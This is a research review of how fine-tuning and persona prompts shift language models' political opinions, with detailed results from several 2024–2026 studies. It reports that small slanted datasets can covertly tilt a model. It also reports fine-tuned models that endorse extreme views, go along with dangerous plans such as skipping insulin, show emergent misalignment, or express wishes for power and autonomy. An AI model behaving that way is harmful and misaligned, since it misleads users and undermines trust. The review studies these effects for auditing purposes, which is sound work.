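A second experiment in the study used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that present something as fact. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on later tasks. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences spreads to behaviour more readily than training on facts.

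That is what we would expect if the persona explanation is right. A conversation in which the assistant defends a conservative view is evidence about the assistant's character, while an article about overdiagnosis is little evidence about its reader. But the two experiments also differ in subject. "Liberal" and "conservative" each cover many opinions, while a view of the gig economy is a single opinion. Teaching the same opinions in both formats would give a cleaner comparison.

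### How much data it takes

Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or all of the roughly 1,000 pairs on gender and sexuality, then measured the effect on its opinions about the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning pairs, the model's scores on the economy and race approached −1, the lowest possible, and its score on immigration fell from about zero to about −0.7. Using 500 pairs instead of 100 had little further effect on the economy and race scores.

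Right-leaning data worked more slowly. The first 100 pairs moved the model clearly to the right on the economy and race, and more data moved it further, though by diminishing amounts. On immigration, the first 100 pairs had almost no effect, and the full set moved the score by only 0.24. The paper's summary that 100 examples robustly shift a model across topics is therefore true of five of the six combinations of topic and political leaning it tested. The exception is a reason not to treat 100 as a general threshold.

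In practice, slanted examples are likely to be a small part of a larger dataset. To imitate this, the researchers mixed 1,000 pairs on gender with all 52,000 general instructions in the Alpaca set, so about 2% of the examples were slanted. Training on this mixture still changed the model's answers on the other topics substantially. Alpaca may account for part of the leftward change, since it moved the model left when used alone, but it can't explain a rightward change. Graham and colleagues also found that spillover persists after mixing with generic data.

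The experiment kept the number of slanted examples at 1,000 and changed only the amount of other data. The 2% result therefore shows that diluting 1,000 slanted examples doesn't remove their effect, but not that 20 slanted examples in a dataset of 1,000 would have the same effect. For this reason, it is worth checking the number of slanted examples in a training set as well as their share.

### Whether larger models shift more

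Chen and colleagues also report that larger models are more susceptible. They trained GPT-2-XL (1.6 billion weights), Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 on three topics and tested them on three, and GPT-3.5's opinions shifted the most.

The evidence that a model's size affects how far its opinions shift is weak. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-3.5, which the researchers assume is above 13 billion weights. GPT-3.5 also differs from the other models in its original training and its fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned it for two passes through the data using OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7B for three passes on their own hardware. The two Llama models, which share pretraining data, are the only closely matched pair, and the larger one shifted less. The researchers attribute this to Llama-2-13B's stronger initial lean to the left, which gave it little room to move further that way.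 That may well be right, but then the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the starting position.

### Training on a whole ideology

Some studies train a model on an entire ideology. They show how far a model's politics can move, but they don't test whether training on one issue changes the model's opinions on others, because the training data covers so many issues that few untrained ones are left to test.

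Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on partisan text in the same 2024 study that compared political questionnaires. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages drawn from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, authors such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and answers generated by GPT-3.5. He trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 passages from sources such as *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell. Both models moved to the intended side on the political tests. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, trained on material meant to integrate the two sides, scored closer to the centre.

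RightWingGPT was trained on 6.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Rozado calls a modest amount. Each topic in IdeoINST has at most about 100,000 words of answers for each side. Chen and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to lean right on all six topics with a small fraction of the amount of data Rozado used, which suggests that most of a broad partisan dataset isn't needed to move a model's overall lean. The rest may still affect what the model knows about each issue and how well it argues.

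In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) asked whether a model can be trained to make finer distinctions than left and right. They defined five positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. On energy, for example, the progressive-left position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, while the left-wing position is to phase them out over a decade.

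Most of their questions and answers came from statements by American politicians on 65 topics. The researchers placed the politicians on the scale using records of who co-sponsored whose bills in Congress, assuming that people who back the same bills have similar politics. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and wrote a question for each, which gave between 2,093 and 6,843 pairs per position. The researchers also added other tasks, such as ranking five statements by how well they fit a position. They then trained three small models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in two stages, first towards a broad political side and then towards one of the five positions.

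Training separated the distant positions well. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the progressive-left models scored 7.38 points to the left of the centrist ones, compared with 2.44 points when the researchers only told the untrained models which position to take. Neighbouring positions stayed close. The progressive-left models scored only about 1.0 point to the left of the left-wing ones (p = 0.52), and the conservative-right models scored 1.9 points to the right of the right-wing ones (p = 0.17), but neither gap is statistically significant.

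A test closer to political behaviour gave a mixed result. The models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and Paschalides and colleagues compared the resulting ideology scores with those of real members of Congress. They counted a score as a match if it was within one standard deviation of the real average for that position. Seven of the 15 fine-tuned models matched, the same number as for models that were not fine-tuned but were told their position in the prompt. Prompting matched all three progressive-left cases but none of the six left-wing and right-wing ones, while fine-tuning matched three of those six and none of the progressive-left cases.

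Training a model on data from moderate conservatives therefore may not give it moderate conservative opinions. The model may end up recognisably on the right, but the trainer has to measure how far from the centre it is.

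## Checking training data that takes no open political position

The right-leaning answers in Chen and colleagues' dataset defend positions that most American readers would recognise as conservative. Companies usually fine-tune on material they may never think of as political, such as replies to customers, advice for staff or explanations in a house style. In July 2026, Graham and colleagues published tests of whether this kind of material also changes a model's politics. They fine-tuned 22 versions of GPT-4.1, each on 50 to 200 examples about economics, music, business finance, workplace policy, food safety or dietary supplements.

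### The training data

The main datasets use 200 questions about economics, such as which tax base is best for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer to that question favours low rates and taxes on consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital distort investment, while the left-leaning one favours progressive taxes on capital income because of the concentration of wealth at the top. Both cite empirical research in dry academic prose without naming a party, and an economist could defend either. The researchers also made a version in the friendlier tone of a chat assistant, and an "applied" version limited to questions a finance department might ask, about portfolios, revenue forecasts and pricing.

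Two pairs of datasets were about music. One pair contrasted a snobbish defence of classical music with a defence of popular taste. The other pair consisted of short, casual answers that favoured country music in one dataset and hip-hop in the other.

The political content is easier to see in some of these datasets than in others. In the workplace data, one answer treats women's higher rate of leaving a company as an urgent systemic problem, and another describes using a colleague's chosen pronouns as basic respect. Many American conservatives would see these as political positions, so a leftward shift after training on this data is less surprising than one after training on pricing advice.

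### How far the shift spreads

Graham and colleagues wrote roughly 500 test prompts and grouped them into categories. Some categories are plainly political, such as criminal justice, and others are less so, such as technology habits. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). Chen and colleagues' scale runs from −1 to +1, so a shift of 0.2 here corresponds to 0.4 on theirs. Breadth is the range of off-target categories in which the shift is too large to be sampling noise.

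Training on the right-leaning academic answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten of the main off-target categories, by between 0.13 (cultural taste) and 0.32 (criminal justice). The average shift was about 0.20, almost as much as the 0.23 shift on economics questions that the model had not seen in training. Training on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left by a similar amount.

Shared arguments might explain some of this. A model that has learned arguments based on incentives and distrust of government spending could apply them to prisons or schools. That explanation works less well for country music. The model trained on country music answers had about a tenth as much training text as the economics models, but it still moved right by an average of 0.22 in the same ten categories, including 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. A liking for country music contains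 no argument about prison sentences, but in the United States it is a clue to how someone votes. A few of the answers also hint at values, for example by complaining about filthy lyrics.

This is better evidence for the persona explanation than anything in the immigration and guns experiments, because the most obvious link between the training answers and the test answers is that the same kind of person would give both. The classical music data also supports this explanation. It moved the model right by 0.19 on both personal relationships and social norms, but left by 0.08 on the environment and 0.10 on politics outside the West. Movement along a single left–right scale would not produce shifts in both directions. Graham and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing.

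The shift was smaller on topics further from politics. Across eight everyday categories, including food, leisure and consumer preferences, the country music model moved right by about 0.11 on average, half its shift in the main categories. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar decline on more distant topics. The researchers chose the categories by hand, so their measure can miss shifts on subjects they didn't think to include.

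### Checks on the measurement

GPT-4.1 was both the model under test and the judge, so the scores need independent support. The researchers used 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills as a negative control. When they repeated the experiments on Google's Gemma-3 12B, every fine-tuned version stayed within 0.015 of the starting model on these prompts, so the judge was not treating any change of tone as political. However, Gemma's shifts on political prompts were also small. The right-leaning economics data moved it only 0.04 to the right, less than the balanced control did.

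A second check used no judge, so a judge's reaction to style could not have affected the results. The researchers turned 159 questions into choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, and a program counted the answer letters. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time after right-leaning economics training and 84% of the time after left-leaning training. With the applied finance data, the figures were 31% and 78%.

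The two methods can still disagree about smaller shifts. After Gemma was trained on classical music, its score from the judge moved left by 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, but in the forced choices Gemma chose the left-leaning option 12 percentage points less often. Even before training, the judge placed Gemma slightly left of centre, but it picked the left-leaning option in only 39% of the forced choices.

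OpinionQA, the test based on Pew surveys, provided a third check. The starting model's answers matched Democrats' better than Republicans', by 0.047 on the 0-to-1 matching scale. Right-leaning economics training reduced this difference to 0.008 by moving the model's answers closer to Republicans', while leaving them just as close to Democrats'. Country music training reversed the difference, to 0.058 in Republicans' favour, mainly by moving the answers much further from Democrats'. It also moved them slightly closer to Republicans' and further from those of Americans as a whole.

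The researchers also tested whether political training affects which literal direction a model chooses. They asked each model 160 questions 50 times each, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The starting model chose right over left 44.5% of the time. This rose to between 47% and 49% in right-trained models and fell to between 36% and 38% in left-trained ones. Right-trained models also preferred clockwise and starboard, but no model's choice between east and west changed.

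The persona explanation has difficulty with this result, because turning right at forks is not a trait of any familiar kind of conservative. The result suggests that the model's representation of the political right overlaps with its representation of the ordinary word "right", as the direction explanation would allow. Graham and colleagues think the effect may be shallow, because east and west did not move. It may also not be general, because Gemma showed almost no such effect in a related test.

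### Few-shot prompting as a preview

Graham and colleagues put five question-and-answer pairs from a training set into the starting model's prompt, with an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Amplification is the shift in the model's opinions after fine-tuning minus the shift from this few-shot prompt. If it is zero, fine-tuning shifted the model's opinions no more than the prompt did.

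On economics itself, five right-leaning examples moved the answers 0.22 to the right, and fine-tuning moved them almost the same amount, 0.23. The table shows the shifts in the off-target categories for the same right-leaning data. Positive numbers mean a rightward shift, the opposite of the paper's sign convention.

| Category | After fine-tuning | With five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
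| Criminal justice | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Politics outside the West | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Environment | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Science and technology | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Moral questions | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| History before 1900 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Health | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Education | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Personal relationships | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Cultural taste | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting shows the direction of the shift from fine-tuning but not its full size. This holds for the left-leaning economics data, where the prompt alone produced nearly 80% of the average shift. For the right-leaning data, the prompt produced about 5% of the shift and moved criminal justice in the wrong direction. The classical music examples were also misleading, because using them in the prompt moved most categories to the left, including criminal justice by 0.19, while fine-tuning on them produced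 a weak rightward shift overall.

One possible reason is that both misleading datasets sound like a professor. With only five examples, the model may have picked up the academic voice and answered other questions as a typical academic would, which in the United States usually means from the left. Two hundred examples give stronger evidence of the speaker's own views. This is a guess, but putting more of the examples in the prompt would test it. The full economics set contains roughly 30,000 words of answers, which would fit in GPT-4.1's prompt. Until someone runs that test, amplification mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of seeing 40 times as many examples.

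The preview fell short by a similar amount when the researchers presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation, and when they replaced the answers with ones written by the fine-tuned model. Describing the persona directly, as an economist who emphasises market efficiency, moved economics answers further right than fine-tuning did, but mainly changed the tone of answers on other subjects.

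The researchers also tried the preview on data from two other studies. The first dataset had been used to train GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious. Researchers then checked for 20 related preferences, such as a wish for more autonomy. The fine-tuned model expressed them in 31.5% of answers on average and the few-shot version in 27.4%, but the two differed widely on some preferences. The fine-tuned model expressed a wish for more power in 51% of answers, compared with 87% for the few-shot version. With the second dataset, the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, the few-shot prompt did not reproduce the harmful behaviour at all.

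The preview takes little compute and is worth running, but only a positive result is informative. If five examples change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, fine-tuning will probably change them at least as much, but the data could still have a large effect even if the five examples don't change those answers.

### Data a company might actually use

The applied datasets had almost as much effect as the academic ones. Training on right-leaning finance answers moved GPT-4.1 0.14 to the right on average, 73% of the shift from the academic right-leaning set. Left-leaning finance answers produced 78% of the shift from the academic left-leaning set, and the workplace advice produced 90%. Training on the finance answers used about a fifth as much text as training on the academic sets, and training on the workplace advice used less than a sixth as much.

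A reviewer reading the finance answers one at a time would probably approve them, because the slant lies in which considerations the answers emphasise across the whole set. It is easier to see by comparing many answers than by looking for one that breaks a rule. A reviewer could ask a second model to write the strongest opposing answer to each question, then count how often the dataset's answers mention the considerations it raises. Graham and colleagues did not test this method, but it would at least show what the dataset consistently leaves out.

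Training on the right-leaning finance data also made the model push back less against delusions and harmful plans unrelated to politics. The researchers used 40 prompts in which users described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as stopping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly a model pushed back, from 0 for complete agreement to 1. The starting model scored 0.74, and the model trained on right-leaning finance answers scored 0.51. Training on the academic version of the right-leaning data raised the score to 0.82, so economic opinions are an unlikely cause. A model trained on supplement sales scored 0.59. The finance and supplement datasets both consist of practical advice to someone who has already decided to invest or buy, which may have taught the models to go along with users' plans. However, training on the left-leaning finance answers barely changed the score, which weakens that explanation.

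### Extreme answers on both sides

The researchers wrote 170 prompts to check whether a model had started to express views that almost nobody would want from it, because an average shift doesn't show this. Of these, 85 probe hard-right views, such as racial hierarchy and antisemitism, and 85 probe hard-left views, such as denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

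Many of these prompts are strongly leading. For example, some state a bigoted claim as if it were already agreed. The researchers also asked eight neutral questions that only name a group or topic and ask for an opinion. The last column of the table shows how often each model expressed an extreme view in reply to these neutral questions.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to neutral questions |
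|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Right-leaning finance | 0.39 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Classical music | 0.31 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
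| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

Right-leaning economics training made the model's answers to the hard-left prompts more extreme, by about as much as its answers to the hard-right prompts. If fine-tuning only moved a model along a left–right scale, its answers to the hard-left prompts would have become less extreme.

The academic tone seems to account for most of the rise on the hard-left prompts. When the training used the same questions with the same slant but in an assistant's tone, the hard-left score reached only 0.14. A general loss of safety training would explain a rise on both sides, but not why the score was lower with an assistant's tone. A model trained to sound academic may treat an extreme claim as a serious position and make the case for it, where an assistant would object. Balanced academic answers, which took neither side, also raised both scores, to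 0.28 and 0.22. Tone doesn't explain everything, though, because switching to an assistant's tone didn't change the right-trained model's score on hard-right prompts.

The type of extreme answer also depended on the training data. The model trained on right-leaning economics accepted claims about race and intelligence when the prompt presented them as scholarship, but resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on pseudoscientific food advice agreed with both hard-left and hard-right claims, as long as they challenged accepted opinion. The workplace model endorsed disruptive political action against fascists.

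A contrarian persona could therefore raise extremity on both sides without any political lean. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other arts. The training answers contained nothing harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of standard test questions. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, caused far less misalignment. The important difference seems to be that the speaker rejects what most people like, as does someone who tells people to ignore food safety rules.

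The extremity results are less certain than the average shifts. The 28% for right-leaning economics comes from eight questions asked 20 times each. The rate varied from 70% on the question about Jewish people to zero on gay marriage and women in leadership, so the 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 48%. The researchers later repeated the hard-right prompts with more samples and again found a clear increase, from 0.14 to 0.40. They did not repeat the hard-left prompts, so the increase on those is based on three answers per prompt.

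These answers would also be easy to miss in a standard survey. On OpinionQA's questions about race, the gap between the model's match with Democrats and its match with Republicans was almost the same after training on each of the economics and music datasets tested, left or right. Yet many of the extreme views that appeared unprompted in the right-trained economics model's answers were about race. Besides giving the survey, an auditor should ask a few open questions about groups of people and sample many answers to each.

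### Tone as a cause

Rewriting the economics answers in an assistant's tone also weakened the average shift, from about 0.20 to 0.13 after right-leaning training and from 0.19 to 0.16 after left-leaning training. The persona explanation predicts this, because answers that sound like the model's usual assistant persona give less evidence that someone else is speaking. Another possible explanation is that text in a familiar style is already probable for the model, so the training loss starts lower and the optimiser may change the weights less. To separate the two explanations, someone could train one copy of the model on each version of the answers until both copies' economics answers had moved equally far, then compare the shifts on other subjects.

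Another experiment went further in isolating the effect of tone by using text with almost no political content. A researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model took the Political Compass test ten times and scored significantly more authoritarian than before fine-tuning. Mixing the rewritten excerpts with an equal number of originals reduced the effect but did not remove it.

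GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. This is a weak check because the same model had written the excerpts and might not detect a slant it had added. The researcher also reports that the fine-tuned model's explanations of its answers showed a political shift, so the result doesn't depend on the test scores alone.

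The same researcher suggests that this could partly explain why assistants lean left, if the style that companies reward in training resembles the writing of people on the left. This is reasonable, but companies also train their models directly on what to say about contentious subjects, and this experiment can't show how much each contributes.

A dataset with a strong house style needs testing even when its content is harmless. A simple test is to fine-tune one copy of the model on the data as it is and another on the same content in plain wording. Any shift that appears only in the first copy must come from the style.

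### Food advice

The food-safety data shows that tone can matter outside politics too. Graham and colleagues wrote three sets of answers to the same questions. The first was rigorous, and the second was openly pseudoscientific, recommending instinct over thermometers. The third gave largely standard advice, including correct storage temperatures, in the warm language of a wellness magazine. The judge scored later answers on a scale from 0 (scientifically rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

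The pseudoscientific data moved the model almost to the end of the scale, by 0.88 on health, 0.87 on weather lore and 0.86 on history. The wellness-style data had about half that effect, 0.49 on health and 0.35 on history, although most of its advice was sound. Its effect would have been hard to predict, because five examples in a prompt moved health answers by only 0.14.

The negative control is less reassuring here than in the political experiments. On the same 46 prompts about hobbies and practical skills, the rigorous data moved scores 0.27 towards rigour, while the wellness-style and pseudoscientific data moved them 0.27 and 0.59 towards credulity. Questions such as how to play a board game have little to do with pseudoscience, so the judge's scores probably depended partly on the models' writing style. Style may also explain some of the shifts on health and history.

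The results on the delusion prompts are harder to dismiss as a matter of style. The wellness-style model's pushback score fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and it tended to sympathise with false beliefs that the starting model had corrected. The pseudoscientific model scored 0.10 and supported nearly every delusion, including a user's reason for skipping insulin.

It was also the only fine-tuned model whose general ability clearly declined. Its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 94.6% to 78.4%, while the wellness-style model's accuracy did not fall. A mathematics test would therefore have revealed a problem only with the dataset that a reviewer could already see was bad, and not with the wellness-style dataset, which looked harmless.

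### When a cultural cue has no clear direction

Preferences with regional or partisan associations do not always move a model's politics in the expected direction, even though the music preferences did. Terry's experiment with sports teams, published in January 2026, changed Qwen2.5-32B's political answers a good deal, but the coastal and Southern versions changed them in much the same way.

The training sets held 98 coastal and 99 Southern examples. Each example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a single name as the answer. Terry had registered the nine political questions in advance. Terry read the probabilities of the five most likely digits instead of sampling ratings from 0 to 9. The starting model rated its support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both fine-tuned versions often gave 0. Both also occasionally rated support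 for gay marriage at 1, whereas the starting model was almost certain to answer 9.

To find out whether these ratings were opinions, Terry asked for 50 explanations of each of the most unusual ones. Some supported the rating, but others contradicted it, gave a different number as the intended rating, or were nonsense. The coastal version's explanations were incoherent more often than the Southern version's. Explanations of ordinary ratings were about as confused as those of unusual ones.

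The format of the training data may be responsible. The model saw the same question with nearly a hundred different answers, and giving each team a roughly equal, small probability minimises the training loss. If the model also spread its probability across the possible ratings, both versions' ratings would scatter in similar ways, whatever teams they had learned. The examples also don't describe a believable person whose politics the model could infer, because no real fan has 98 favourite teams. The country music answers, by contrast, responded to varied questions and often gave reasons. The two sets of teams may also have overlapped, since states such as Florida and South Carolina are both Southern and coastal.

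Nine questions are too few to rule out a modest political tilt. If training had no effect on lean, each answer would be equally likely to move left or right, and at least eight would have to move the same way for chance to be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04). Seven or more would move the same way by chance 18% of the time. The actual test is even weaker, because the questions about the Democratic and Republican parties partly measure the same thing. A shift as small as Gemma's 0.04 after right-leaning economics training would equal about a third of a point on Terry's scale, which the scatter in the ratings could easily hide.

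Because each version was trained only once, the experiment also can't show whether the remaining differences between the two came from the teams or from chance. Several runs on each set, and a third set of equally short answers with no regional association, would show whether the teams mattered.

Terry suggests that the models had merely learned to express opinions, which would also explain why the versions resembled each other. Woodruff's experiment gives some reason to doubt that learning to express opinions is generally enough to cause large changes. Training on popular tastes caused much less misalignment than training on unpopular ones, including in the same Qwen model, although both taught the model to state preferences. Misalignment is different from a political shift, however, and a model could become more willing to take sides on abortion without becoming hostile.

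## Comparing leftward and rightward training

In Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, right-leaning training mostly moved models further than left-leaning training did. That could mean that models move more easily to the right, or only that these models started on the left and had further to go in that direction, and the size of the shifts doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Room to move

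Suppose a model starts with a lean score of −0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1. It can move at most 0.2 leftward but up to 1.8 rightward. If left-leaning training takes it to −0.95 and right-leaning training takes it to −0.2, the rightward shift is 0.6, four times the leftward shift of 0.15.

A fairer comparison divides each shift by the room available:

share of room used = (score after training − starting score) / (limit − starting score)

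The limit is −1 for leftward training and +1 for rightward training. In the example, leftward training moved the model 75% of the way to its limit and rightward training moved it 33%, so leftward training now has the larger effect. This measure becomes unreliable near the end of the scale. For a model that starts at −0.95, a chance movement of 0.03 to the left would count as 60% of the distance to the limit.

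People who plan to deploy the model may care more about its final position than how far it moved. The left-trained copy ends 0.95 from neutral, while the right-trained copy ends 0.2 from neutral and still leans left, so a large rightward shift can produce the more moderate model.

Researchers can better compare how easily a model moves left or right if both kinds of training start equally far from neutral. They could test rightward training on questions where the starting model scores −0.4 and leftward training on questions where it scores +0.4. In both cases, the score would have to cross neutral and move 1.4 points to reach the far end of the scale. But a left-leaning model will score +0.4 on few questions, and those may concern unusual subjects. Researchers could instead use balanced data to bring the model close to neutral before training it in either direction.

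### Paired results from 2026

The table shows how far each of the paired datasets from Graham and colleagues moved the model's off-target answers in the direction of the training. Judge and forced-choice scores run from 0 to 1. The OpinionQA figures are changes in the gap between the model's match with Democrats and its match with Republicans. Sizes are therefore comparable within a row but not always between rows.

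| Training answers | Model and measure | Rightward shift | Leftward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | GPT-4.1, judge | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Economics, academic tone | GPT-4.1, OpinionQA | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Economics, academic tone | Gemma-3 12B, judge | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Economics, academic tone | Gemma-3 12B, forced choice | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Economics, assistant tone | GPT-4.1, judge | 0.13 | 0.16 |
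| Finance | GPT-4.1, judge | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Country or hip-hop | GPT-4.1, judge | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Classical or popular music | GPT-4.1, judge | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The rightward shift is larger in five rows and the leftward shift in three. Which one is larger varies with the model, the measure, and even the tone of the same economics answers. Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. For the academic economics data, the paper's separate category figures average 0.20 and 0.19, while its summary gives 0.19 and 0.17. For criminal justice alone, the 95% interval on the rightward shift runs from 0.22 to 0.42.

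Gemma's results are the hardest to attribute to chance because the same pattern appeared in all three training configurations, which differed in the rank of the LoRA correction and the number of passes through the data. Left-leaning training produced the larger shift according to the judge, but right-leaning training did in the forced choices.

Room to move can't explain this, because on both measures Gemma moved further in the direction where it had less room. By the judge's score, it started slightly left of centre, and leftward training moved it 21% of the available distance, compared with 7% for rightward training. In the forced choices, it started right of centre, and leftward training moved it 11% of the available distance, compared with 46% for rightward training.

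### What "balanced" data does

Graham and colleagues also trained models on balanced answers to the economics questions. For example, the balanced answer on the best tax base gives the efficiency argument for taxing goods that people will buy at almost any price, and the objection that these are often necessities, so the tax would fall on the poor. Training on these answers moved GPT-4.1 about 0.05 to the right in the ten main off-target categories. The researchers conclude that balanced economics data still has right-leaning implications relative to the starting model.

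Part of this rightward shift is expected, because a left-leaning model has to move right to reproduce training answers that lean neither way. On economics itself, the judge scored the starting GPT-4.1 at 0.54, slightly left of the midpoint, and the balanced-trained copy at 0.50, so even a move to the midpoint counts as a rightward shift. OpinionQA shows a similar pattern. Balanced training brought GPT-4.1's answers closer to those of Americans as a whole and of both parties' supporters, but the move was larger toward Republicans (0.028) than toward Democrats (0.015).

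Gemma's forced choices don't fit this account, because they moved further from an even split after balanced training. The model chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before the training and 32% afterwards. The academic tone of the balanced answers may be partly responsible, since balanced answers in an assistant's tone moved GPT-4.1 by less than 0.02 on average, and balanced finance answers moved it by less than 0.01.

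"Balanced" can mean that the training answers give both sides equal weight, that they match average public opinion, or that they leave the model's lean unchanged. Even-handed answers leave the lean unchanged only if the model is already at the centre. Otherwise, a company that wants to preserve the lean would need answers that lean as far as the starting model does, which it might not want to defend in public.

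The shifts can also be measured from the balanced copy instead of the starting model. In the judge's ratings, right-leaning economics training put GPT-4.1 about 0.14 to the right of the balanced copy, and left-leaning training put it 0.22 to the left. In the forced choices, right-leaning training produced the larger shift. The balanced copy chose the left-leaning option 60% of the time, the right-trained copy 37 percentage points less often, and the left-trained copy 24 points more often. For Gemma, measuring from the balanced copy removes most of the difference between the two shifts in the forced choices, which become 11 points to the right and 13 to the left.

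### Steering by prompt

The clearest reports that models move more easily to the right than to the left come from studies that changed the prompt without changing the weights. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, published in July 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues audited seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They put a description of a political persona in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. The personas were economically left or right, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, each at three strengths. Every model answered 70 questionnaire statements ten times per persona.

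The audit placed models on a plane with an economic and a social axis, each running from 0 to 100. It measured displacement, the straight-line distance between a model's positions with and without the persona. With the strongest personas, the average displacement was 51.97 for the economic right and 37.76 for the economic left. It was 49.30 for authoritarian personas and 25.50 for libertarian ones.

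Bućan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the models start. Without a persona, all seven were on the progressive half of the social axis, and all but Grok were also on the economic left, so they had more room to move under rightward and authoritarian prompts. To check this, the researchers measured how far each model ended from its persona's extreme. On the economic axis this reversed the order, with left-wing personas ending closer to their extreme (7.85 points away) than right-wing ones (11.48). The researchers warn that anyone who reports only how far a model moves may mistake an off-centre start for greater compliance.

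Starting position explains the economic results well but only part of the difference between authoritarian and libertarian personas. Authoritarian personas moved models further and ended closer to their extreme, 17.09 points away compared with 27.27 for libertarian ones. The social axis measures progress against tradition, which doesn't quite match these personas, but the questionnaire also has an axis for liberty against state authority. Models started near the middle of that axis, at an average of 56 out of 100. Authoritarian personas lowered their scores by 49.9 points, or 89% of the distance to the end of the scale, while libertarian personas raised them by 29.3 points, or about two-thirds of the distance to the other end.

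Five of the seven models scored less far left on the economic axis with the strongest left-wing persona than with the middle one, so a comparison that uses the strongest personas understates how far left these models can go. A model's starting position also depends partly on its reluctance to answer, because a model that mostly answers "neutral" will look moderate until a prompt gets it to choose. The models gave neutral answers to 38% of statements without a persona and to 2% with the strongest left-wing one. Without a persona, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview.

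A follow-up found something like spillover using personas that combined views on the economy and government power but didn't mention tradition. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved all seven models across the midpoint to the traditional side, while the other three personas left every model on the progressive side. Counting only crossings would make spillover look limited to right-wing prompts, because the models began on the progressive side and could become more progressive without crossing the midpoint.

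None of this shows what fine-tuning does. Bućan and colleagues note that training has more permanent effects than prompting and could change the limits they observed. Graham and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning on GPT-4.1, using the same economics test questions. Describing a right-leaning economist in the prompt moved the answers 0.35 to the right, while describing a left-leaning one moved them only 0.13 to the left. Fine-tuning moved them 0.23 to the right and 0.26 to the left, so it did not reproduce the larger rightward shift seen with prompting.

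### When a left-wing label moves a model right

In some persona studies, small models moved against the instruction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* added the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had seven open models answer the Political Compass test as each person. The right-authoritarian label moved every model right and towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. The left-libertarian label moved every model towards the libertarian end, but three of the four smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, moved right on the economic axis. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right with the left-libertarian label (2.83 points) than with the right-authoritarian one (1.59 points).

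An earlier experiment makes it doubtful that this is a stable property of small models. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) used the same four models, persona collection and labels. The table gives the economic shifts after the left-libertarian label in both experiments. The axis runs from −10 to +10, and positive numbers mean a rightward shift.

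| Model | Bernardelle and colleagues | *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr-7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

All four changed direction in the later experiment, which first cleaned up the persona descriptions. Small models are sensitive to such details, so even this seemingly small change could have a large effect. In the same experiment, rewording the prompt moved Mistral's average position by 1.5 points on the social axis.

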